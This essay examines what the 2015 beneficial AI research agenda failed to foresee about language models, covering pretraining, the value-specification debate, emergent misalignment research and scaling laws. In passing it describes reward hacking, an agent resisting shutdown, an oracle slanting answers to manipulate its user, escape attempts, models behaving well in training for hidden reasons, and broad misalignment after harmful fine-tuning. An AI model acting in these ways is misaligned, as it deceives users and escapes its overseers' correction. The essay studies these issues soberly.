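# What the 2015 beneficial AI research agenda did not foresee about language models

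## The 2015 agenda and the kind of AI it had in mind

The 2015 agenda for beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) is a short document that lists research meant to make AI dependable and good for society. It first circulated in January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published it that December as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology.

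In 2015, Russell and his co-authors pictured AI as an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts in them towards some objective. The AI systems that came to matter most over the next decade were language models, which learn by predicting text. Judging how much the agenda missed, and whether its picture of AI explains the misses, first requires knowing what the document contains.

### The conference and the letter

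From January 2 to 5, 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four themes: law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass its makers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the research agenda with input from attendees, and János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first version.

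The agenda accompanied an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute announced on January 11 in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The letter calls for research on making AI robust and beneficial and attaches the agenda as examples of such research. The institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives "over 8,000" signatures in the text and 11,251 on a counter. The signers included the three founders of DeepMind; the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio; and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and later co-founded OpenAI.

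Signing the letter did not commit anyone to everything in the attached agenda. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell was unsure how many signers meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, one of the agenda's long-term topics. But the letter itself describes AI as the construction of intelligent agents, in nearly the same words as the agenda, so thousands of people did put their names to that description.

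The text changed little between the draft of January 23, 2015 and the printed version, and the passages on agents did not change in substance. Mallah (2017) later mapped safety research for the institute and acknowledged borrowing heavily from the agenda, among other documents.

### What the agenda covers

Russell and colleagues write that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and they repeat the warning in the section on economics. The document has a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half opens with economics: which jobs machines will take over and when, which markets AI might disrupt, what policies could help people who lose work, and whether measures such as GDP still capture how well an automated economy is doing. Law and ethics come next, covering autonomous weapons, privacy, liability for self-driving cars, and the duties of computer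 scientists.

The rest is computer science, under four headings. The long-term half uses the same four headings but has no separate sections on economics or law.

| Heading | The question | Short-term examples | Long-term examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proofs about operating systems and about the designs of agents | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
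| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Faulty requirements; rules for a self-driving car in an emergency | Giving powerful agents human values |
| Security | How can we prevent manipulation by unauthorised parties? | Software flaws, intrusions, malware | "Containers" for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Passing control between a vehicle's computer and a person | Systems that do not resist shutdown |

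"Long-term" refers to a level of ability, at which systems learn from experience with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues give no date for reaching it. They argue that a more than negligible chance of getting there is enough to justify some research now, as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance, and they point to the poor record of confident denials. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues were more cautious about when advanced AI might arrive than about what sort of machine it would be.

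### An agent in separate parts

Russell and colleagues write that AI research had concentrated on agents for about 20 years, and that an agent's intelligence was, in everyday terms, its "ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". By this standard, which comes from statistics and economics, a good decision is the one with the best prospects given what the agent knows. The word "inferences" could cover a system that only predicts, but the examples that follow are mostly machines that act. Self-driving cars appear under liability, ethics, verification, validity and control. Weapons appear under law and ethics and again under control, and automated trading systems are also mentioned.

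The design of these agents comes from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, which divides an agent into modules. In a self-driving car they would work roughly like this:

- The state estimate is the car's best guess about the present: its own position and speed, the cyclist on the right, the wet road.
- The predictive model gives the likely results of each action, such as how far the car will slide if it brakes now.
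- The utility function scores outcomes, so that the car can compare a late arrival with a dented door or an injured cyclist.
- The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action.
- The learning element improves the other parts with experience.

GiveWell describes the same procedure as a sequence. The agent identifies possible actions, uses a model of the world to estimate their consequences, scores the actions by those consequences, and selects one with a high or the highest score. In symbols, an agent that believes the world to be in state x picks the action a with the largest expected utility:

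EU(a) = Σ P(s | x, a) × U(s)

The sum is over the possible outcomes s. P is an outcome's probability under the predictive model, and U is its score under the utility function.

One of the agenda's questions is how a vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a large and nearly certain material cost. The answer would depend on the car's utility function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that swerving will certainly wreck a parked car, which has a utility of −20,000, while staying in lane carries a 1% chance of injuring a pedestrian. If the utility function puts an injury at −1,000,000, staying in lane has an expected utility of −10,000, so the car stays in lane. If it puts an injury at −5,000,000, staying in lane has an expected utility of −50,000, so the car swerves. The car's cameras, predictions and steering are the same in both cases, and its values are in one module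 that an engineer can read and change.

This separation matters for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification. Engineers had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in this way. Russell and colleagues thought it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems too, particularly those made of components, since guarantees about the parts could combine into a guarantee about the whole. They did not think it would be easy, because a robot's designer knows its environment only in part and learning makes a system harder to verify. The statistical guarantees then available for learning mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, and even there they needed impractically large amounts of data.

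### The vacuum cleaner

In the agenda's notation, a theorem about an agent takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with a proof, the agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an example from the textbook.

A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container. Suppose the room holds 10 grams of dirt and the robot scores one point for each gram it collects. Cleaning the room as the designer intended scores 10, but dumping the dirt back onto the carpet and collecting it again brings the score to 20. After n such rounds the score is 10 × (n + 1), and it keeps rising until the battery runs out. The best plan by the designer's own measure is therefore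 to keep dumping and collecting the same dirt.

The fault is in the robot's requirement to collect as much dirt as possible, which it can meet by dumping dirt and collecting it again. Its model correctly predicts what will happen when it empties the container, and a proof that it collects as much dirt as possible would be correct. Russell and colleagues recommend scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead. If the robot loses a point for every gram on the carpet at the end of each minute, dumping dirt lowers its score and can never raise it. They add that nobody can prove a requirement is the right one, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

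The fault can also arise when nobody programs the robot to plan. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding certain behaviour, which makes that behaviour more likely. A robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects might empty its container by accident during practice, collect the same dirt for a second reward, and so become more likely to empty the container again. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. Both versions of the example depend on a machine with one job, which somebody has stated as a quantity to maximise.

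### Where language comes in

A language model has a different starting point. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and it gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. After "the robot emptied its dirt", it might give 70% to "container", 10% to "onto" and small shares to thousands of other continuations. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its values so that it gives more probability to whatever came next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

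P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The same network can write. It selects a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Unlike the agenda's agent, a language model fresh from pretraining is almost entirely a predictive model. Its training score measures how well it predicted the text, not what happens after someone reads its output. It has no separate utility function, like the one in the car example, that an engineer could edit.

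The word "language" occurs in the agenda only in the references, in the names of conferences. The agenda mentions systems that handle language in one sentence, which lists recent successes of AI in "component tasks": speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering. The phrase suggests that translation and question answering, like walking, were among the many abilities a complete agent might need. Elsewhere, the agenda mentions emails and phone lines as material for surveillance, in a question about privacy, and a body of law as something too hard to turn into a utility function.

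The agenda comes closest to language models in a parenthesis in its long-term section on verification. Russell and colleagues hope there for a theory that would let formal tools anticipate and control the behaviour of physical systems, including those that "cannot be easily described in the standard agent formalism". Their first example is "powerful prediction systems". They knew that the agent formalism did not cover everything, but they did not ask what a powerful prediction system would be like, how people would use it or how it might go wrong.

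### The companion survey

The institute also produced a longer list, the 34-page *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which repeats most of the agenda's text and adds many more specific questions. Its compilers thank Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for the agenda. They also drew on strategic questions from Luke Muehlhauser and on the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that did mathematical research on smarter-than-human AI. The new material covers containing an AI, detecting escape attempts, the possible manipulation of users by an AI, the stability of an AI's goals, forecasting and policy. The word "language" does appear here, but it refers to programming languages and to the communication of chimpanzees and humans.

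The 2015 agenda also discusses building a "Tool AI" instead of an agent. One example is an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions about the world as accurately as possible, much like a chatbot. The agenda suggests that if such a system improved itself to the point of superintelligence, it might acquire a goal of gaining knowledge and slant its answers so that its user would run certain experiments. An earlier section defines preferences so broadly that any system that does very well by some measure can be described as preferring to do well by it. By that definition, a very capable tool also has preferences, so the vocabulary of agents applies to it too.

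GiveWell gave more weight to the alternative. In August 2015 it said people might plausibly create AI tools without an agent's architecture before they created advanced agents, as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had already argued. So people at the time, including some who took the agenda seriously, were considering alternatives to the agent picture.

The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016) probably first appeared in January 2015, although the institute's page for it is dated January 25, 2016. The difference matters because a document from a year later would be poor evidence of what people foresaw in January 2015. GiveWell had already listed the survey as a source by August 2015, and referred to the table of contents on its third page. The survey's references also include a web page accessed in January 2015. The institute's call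 for grant proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), directs applicants to the survey as its "most comprehensive list" of example questions. The call's page bears a December date, but the text seems to be from January 2015, because it describes the funding as "announced this month" and sets a first deadline of March 1, 2015. Applications opened on January 22, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

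The dates on the institute's pages are unreliable. For example, the open letter's page is dated October 28, 2015, more than nine months after the institute announced the letter. The survey most likely dates from late January 2015, and from August at the latest. That is close enough to the agenda to treat the survey as the same circle's thinking from the same period.

### What counts as a failure to anticipate

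With two documents to search, a failure to anticipate some later development can take these forms:

- Absent: neither the agenda nor the survey raises it under any name.
- Survey-only: the survey raises it and the agenda does not.
- Misdescribed: one of the documents raises it in a form that does not fit what happened, for instance by tying it to the wrong kind of system or the wrong cause.

A word search alone cannot show whether the agenda foresaw a development, because much of today's vocabulary did not exist in 2015. A better test is whether a researcher who took up one of the 2015 questions as written would have ended up working on the later problem. The mildest verdict, "survey-only," means that somebody in the circle had the idea but it did not reach the shorter document that went out with the letter. A development can also get a mixed verdict if it appears only in the survey and the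 survey gets its form wrong.

The warning that the list is not exhaustive is a fair defence of an omission, because the list was meant only to give examples. The survey's compilers expected some important questions to be missing. The defence has some limits, though, because the institute sent applicants for about $6 million in grants to these documents for suitable topics. A missing topic was therefore less likely to attract a proposal, although the call was open to other topics.

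A wrong assumption is a different kind of error from an omission, because it is built into the problems already on the list. Adding a hundred more problems about agents with separate modules and written objectives would have made the list much closer to exhaustive, but the assumption would have been just as wrong. If the important machines turn out to have no utility function that anyone can read, research on proving things about that module cannot be applied to them.

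Much of the agenda is conditional, and this charge holds only where the agenda assumes the agent picture without an "if". Russell and colleagues argue that if a system selects the actions that best complete its task, then it has a reason to avoid shutdown. A machine that does not select its actions in this way is not a counterexample, because the argument does not cover it. The definition of validity, however, does make an unconditional assumption. It asks how to ensure that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours, which assumes that somebody has written those requirements.

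## General-purpose models trained to predict text

The written requirement in pretraining is to predict text well, which leaves out nearly everything people now use language models for. Nobody specified translation, legal advice or programming for the early models, yet a single network learned to do some of each. Russell and colleagues had instead pictured engineers first deciding what good behaviour means "in each application domain" and then building a system that behaved that way.

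### How pretraining works

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance. The list for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 50,257 entries. Training then repeats the same steps many times:

1. The network takes a stretch of text and, at every position, gives a probability to each token on the list, using only the tokens before that position.
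2. A program finds the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability.
3. The program averages the penalties over all positions. This average is the loss.
4. For each of the network's adjustable values, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers it.

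For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Nobody has to label the text, because the text itself supplies the right answer at each position.

Suppose a network must continue a lease that reads "The tenant must pay the". It gives 60% to "rent", 25% to "landlord", 5% to "deposit" and 10% to everything else. If the next word is "rent", the penalty is −log 0.60, or 0.51 with natural logarithms. If it is "deposit", the penalty is −log 0.05, or 3.00. If the network had earlier given 20% to "pay" and 50% to "the", the penalties for "pay the rent" would be 1.61, 0.69 and 0.51, and the loss would be their average, 0.94. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over GPT-3's list of tokens would have a loss of 10.82.

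Because the penalty is logarithmic, a network also gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. If "rent" follows in 60% of similar leases and something else in the other 40%, a network that assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.67. A network that assigns them 90% and 10% averages 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.98. A network therefore scores best by matching how often things occur in text, whether or not the text is true or decent. If most pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, the network scores better by predicting that mistake.

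### Why prediction teaches more than wording

After "The keys to the cabinet", a network that has learned English grammar gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Knowing some geography helps with "The capital of Australia is". Other continuations require a calculation. Suppose a lease charges £20 for each week the rent is late, and a letter later in the same text gives the total fee for a tenant who paid three weeks late. The token for the amount is "60". A network that has learned only to expect an amount of money there might give "60" a 1% chance, for a penalty of 4.61. A network that can multiply might give it 90%, for a penalty of 0.11.

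Training keeps adjustments that happen to improve multiplication because they also lower the loss, even though developers never ask for multiplication. The pressure to learn it is weak, since most tokens need no arithmetic. If one token in a thousand is like the "60" in the letter, learning to multiply lowers the loss by only 0.0045. A network can also lower its loss by memorising, so a low loss does not prove that it can reason about a new problem. Larger networks reach a lower loss and tend to pick up more of these rarely needed skills.

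### From one model per task to one model for many

Researchers were training models to predict the next word long before 2015. In 2018 this became the usual first stage in building systems for other language tasks. OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model, published that June, on about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained copies of it further on particular tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. These copies beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. Google's BERT, released in October, was trained to fill in words missing from a text, using the words on both sides. As an engineer in 2015 would have expected, both models still needed labelled examples and usually a separate copy for each task.

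GPT-3 made that extra training unnecessary for many tasks. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and get the French for it. The network's adjustable values don't change during this process. The examples are text for it to continue, and pretraining had rewarded it for continuing patterns such as a list of word pairs. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64% correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71% with dozens of them. In August 2021, researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

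In late 2026, a single model can draft a lease, translate it, compare it with a statute, write software to collect the rent, and help prove a new theorem. Much of this breadth comes from pretraining, although developers then train the model further, including on human preferences.

Russell and colleagues foresaw machines this broad, but the long-term half of their agenda combines breadth with better-than-human performance and the power to act. Language models became broad before they had either. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks, but it did many of them badly and could only produce text. It fit neither half of the agenda, because most of the examples in the short-term half are systems with one job, and the long-term half concerns systems much more capable than GPT-3.

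Proofs about components are also hard to apply to a network like this, because they require a statement of what each part is supposed to do. A pretrained network has layers, but it does not have one layer for law and another for French, and adjusting a single value can affect how it handles both. Engineers could try to prove that the training program computes the loss correctly, and the agenda mentions proofs of this kind for reinforcement learning. They could not tell from such a proof how the network will answer a question about eviction. The agenda also mentions "partial programs", in which a designer fixes some of a program's structure and leaves the rest to learning. The designer has to know which constraints the task requires, but a general-purpose model has no single task.

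### The law as a test case

Russell and colleagues use the law to show how hard it is to write values down. A utility function for a body of law would need to settle in advance how the law applies to anything that might happen. They write that "even a literal rendition of the law" is "far beyond our current capabilities" and would work badly anyway, because the people who write laws count on others to interpret them flexibly.

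The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the well-known example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A literal utility function for this rule might subtract 100 points whenever a vehicle enters. An agent with that function would keep out an ambulance unless somebody had thought to make an exception for ambulances. Somebody would also have to think of exceptions for wheelchairs and for an old army truck that veterans want to mount as a war memorial.

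A current language model asked to apply a ban on vehicles will let an ambulance in and explain why, although nobody gave it a list of exceptions. Its training text includes statutes and the judgments, textbooks and arguments in which people worked out what statutes meant. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, passed a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the United States. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In pretraining, a model learns only to predict likely text, and an invented case with a believable name, court and date can be a likely continuation of a legal argument.

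The models have not strictly refuted the agenda's sentence, because a model's answer about one case does not score every possible outcome and may change if the user words the case differently. But the models do interpret rules flexibly, case by case. Russell and colleagues thought only people could do this, because people "already embody the background value systems that artificial agents may lack". Language models learned enough of that background from text to interpret many rules sensibly, and nothing in the agenda suggests that they would.

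*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* comes closer to anticipating how language models would learn about ethics. It asks whether ethics should be formulated directly or learned from human "behaviors, brains, writings, etc". It warns that learned ethics would be hard to inspect, could easily misconstrue context, and might overfit, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the result fails on new ones. The agenda itself mentions inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do. The survey's mention of "writings" points in the right direction, but it envisions a project to teach a machine ethics, whereas language models learned about ethics as a by-product of learning to predict text of all kinds.

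### The dispute over specifying values

Part of the old case for pessimism may need revising if a model can identify which outcomes people would call good. Barnett (2023) made this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Barnett distinguishes specifying human values from making an AI pursue them. Specifying them means producing an explicit function whose judgments of outcomes roughly match those of ordinary people. An AI that merely understands human values does not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. A program could describe an outcome to a model like GPT-4 and use the answer as a score. It could then compute U(s), the part of the self-driving car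 that rates how bad an injury is, by asking a language model.

Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers had presented specification as a hard problem in its own right and should now be somewhat more optimistic. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. He put the point more simply a year later, writing that around 2015, people who theorised about AI safety, particularly on the online forum LessWrong, commonly expected designers to give an AI a subtly wrong goal, which the AI would then follow to the letter. Language models usually do what the user meant. The agenda's vacuum cleaner follows its goal in the literal way he describes, but a language model told to clean up as much dirt as possible would be unlikely to suggest emptying the container onto the carpet.

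Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting the right thing into a superintelligence's preferences, which was harder still because human values contain so much. He had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would not bring the machine much closer to working. Soares objected that everyday moral questions are the wrong test. He said it is easy to know whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but much harder to name something that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can.

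To see why Soares's objection matters, suppose a model scores 99.9% of outcomes about right, and an agent searches a million outcomes for the highest score. About a thousand of the scores will be wrong. If even one of them belongs to a disaster that the model rates above every good outcome, the agent will choose the disaster. A model whose judgments are reliable enough for conversation may therefore be a poor target for a powerful optimiser.

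The older texts support parts of both accounts. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger described a genie that understands exactly what a wisher means and does something else, which fits MIRI's reply. But as Barnett points out, the genie does care about the utility function its programmers gave it. In the essay, the trouble starts because the programmers did not understand human values well enough to write a good one.

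*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), which the agenda cites, also describes both problems. Soares argues that designers must build a system to pursue human intentions as well as understand them. People, for example, do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. He also calls specifying values by hand "difficult if not impossible" and safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "no easy task".

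Soares's alternative was to train a system on labelled examples, as engineers do with programs that recognise cats, but he expected problems with this too. Given examples of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, a system might learn to value human-shaped things that look happy, and start building cheap mechanical dolls. He added that a system with a good enough model of humans "may already have the data needed" to know that people care about the difference between dolls and humans, if someone asks it the right question. Barnett later made a similar argument about GPT-4, although Soares thought the hard part would be designing a system to use the information correctly.

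MIRI's researchers did not foresee that an AI would be able to discuss human values sensibly before it became too powerful to correct. In Bensinger's essay, programmers have to set the goals of a simple "seed" AI before it can understand what they mean, and by the time it does understand, it is too powerful to correct. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from before the agenda, also puts the values in a utility function and sets aside the reinforcement learning systems of its day. On these assumptions, a machine comes to understand human values too late for that understanding to help anyone build it. GPT-4, however, could discuss ethics sensibly while its developers could still retrain it or switch it off. Bensinger accepted part of this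 in a remark that Barnett quotes, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early.

Yudkowsky (2015), however, argued in *The Value Loading Problem* that the most important issues arise with AI far smarter than people, so good behaviour from GPT-4 does not refute him. It does weaken one argument for expecting failure, that nobody could give a machine a usable description of what people value. The agenda relied on that argument too, and its examples of the law and the vacuum cleaner both involve requirements that are hard to write. Russell and colleagues separately raise the problem of motivation, warning that capable agents may try to manipulate or control their own reward signals.

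People still disagree about whether a model that talks sensibly about values will also act on them. MIRI's side argues that training tends to correct false beliefs about physics or economics, because they lead to bad predictions, but may leave a wrong goal uncorrected, because a system could behave well during training for reasons of its own. Critics answer that developers choose what to penalise, and can penalise cruelty as well as bad arithmetic. They also ask how anyone knows that a model merely predicts good behaviour rather than preferring it. The critics are right that training can shape conduct, but it can do so directly only in the situations it includes, so a great deal depends on how models behave in situations it leaves out.

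### How learned concepts carry over to new situations

Russell and colleagues asked in the agenda how a machine's versions of "high-level human concepts" would generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts", and noted that little work on this existed. They suggested that if machines could learn some concepts reliably, designers might use those concepts to define tasks and constraints. Developers now do something like this when they instruct a model in plain English to be honest or to avoid causing harm. This passage and the parenthesis about "powerful prediction systems" are the closest the agenda comes to anticipating language models.

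*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives the question more prominence. Its passage opens with "Reliable generalization of concepts", where the printed agenda has "Strong guarantees for machine learning methods". The survey also describes how a superintelligent system would have more actions and plans available than the weaker systems on which researchers had tested its ethics, so the ethics would have to carry over to cases that nobody could test in reality.

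The LessWrong page *complexity of value* gives one reason to expect trouble. A system that learns to get right answers to many different problems acquires a general skill that also works on new problems. But values, on this view, have no simple core, so a system that has learned to do the right thing on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on a very different problem D. By the same reasoning, one might expect a model that learns to behave badly in one area to stay much the same in others.

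In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one subject often makes it give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. If a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved model on dangerous advice about home wiring, the developer would expect its wiring advice to get worse, but the model may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to wiring.

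The bad behaviour is broad but uneven, appearing more on some test questions than on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes in the course of training, the model's state beforehand and the data. Many settings of a network's adjustable values can fit the same narrow examples, and some might confine the bad behaviour to the subject of those examples. The researchers tried to reach such settings by changing the learning schedule, which governs how training proceeds from step to step. They found no strong runs that fitted the examples equally well and scored better on broad alignment. They tried this with only one narrow fine-tuning, and their schedules may have missed a setting that confines the behaviour.

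The model's state before fine-tuning helped explain the unevenness. When a network processes a question, it produces internal numbers called activations. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations for the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict differences in how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the pretrained network and the version trained to follow instructions. The misaligned model's scores usually differed from the pretrained network's, although the two showed some signs of rising and falling together. Fine-tuning therefore does not seem to simply undo the instruction training and uncover the pretrained network, but pretraining may still influence which questions get misaligned answers.

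Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations, and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on the training examples and those on the test questions. One explanation is that the network represents many kinds of bad conduct in much the same way, so training on one kind affects the others. The overlap fits this explanation but could have other causes.

If the explanation is right, values inside a language model are more closely connected than the "no simple core" view suggests. This could help developers, since training a model in a few kinds of good conduct might improve its conduct in others. But a narrow set of bad examples could also worsen its conduct in many areas. A researcher who pursued the agenda's question about concepts in 2015 could well have come to study this problem. However, Russell and colleagues were asking about very capable systems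 in radically new situations, while emergent misalignment appeared in existing models after a small amount of extra training.

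## Scaling laws and emergent capabilities

The average effect of making a language model bigger has been much easier to predict than emergent misalignment, which surprised the people who found it. A larger network trained on more text reaches a lower loss, and since 2020 researchers have had formulas for how much lower. But nobody can tell from these formulas which new abilities the lower loss will bring.

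### Loss as a power of size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes on web text. The smallest had 768 parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets, and the largest had 1.5 billion. When text and computing power were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

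This is a power law, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a network with 1 billion parameters, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. A network would have a loss of about 2.4 if it gave every correct token a probability of 9%, and about 1.7 if it gave every correct token 19%.

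The returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for efficiently allocated computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

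Other researchers had found power laws for the amount of data as early as 2001, but Kaplan and colleagues followed some of their trends over more than seven orders of magnitude. They admitted having no solid theory to explain the trends, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. The laws are therefore empirical, like the early gas laws, and could fail outside the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues expected theirs to fail eventually, because text is never perfectly predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero.

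### How to divide a training budget

Training a network takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it reads. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the network larger. With ten times the computing power, a developer following their advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text.

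*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exponents seem to favor text over size, since the loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters, but the exponent for text describes networks that have too little of it. For networks with plenty of text, Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, in which one part of the loss depends on size and another on the number of training steps. Ten times as many steps shrink the second part to 17% of what it was, so further steps eventually help little and size becomes the limit.

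Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and later, larger models used about the same amount of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then found that these models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. A developer with ten times the computing power should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

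Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule, which makes the adjustments to a network smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every network. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, so their measurements for smaller amounts of text were too high. Most of their networks were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

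The DeepMind formula has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because more than one word can follow "The tenant must pay the". The second part is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28.

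They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the size term is 406.4 / 4,868, or 0.083, and the text term is 410.7 / 2,517, or 0.163. Adding the constant term, 1.69, gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each point. The DeepMind formula fitted these points badly. Its margin of error was also too small, since it would have required about 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. DeepMind's paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions.

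| Part of Chinchilla's predicted loss | Fit published in 2022 | Corrected fit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Cost of limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals are close, but the part of the loss that more parameters and text could remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The correction also resolved a contradiction in DeepMind's results. The faulty constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, as do the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, so their main advice still holds.

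### Progress that a company could plan and buy

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer usually knows its training budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. It can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It can train a series of small networks, fit a scaling law to their losses, and use that law to estimate the large model's loss before paying to train it.

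Suppose a company considers training a model with ten times the computing power used for Chinchilla. Increasing parameters and training tokens by the same factor gives about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.92, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Managers can price the chips, electricity and text in advance and decide whether a reduction of 0.05 is worth the cost. In most research nobody can predict what ten times the money will achieve, but here the company can, as long as loss is the result it cares about.

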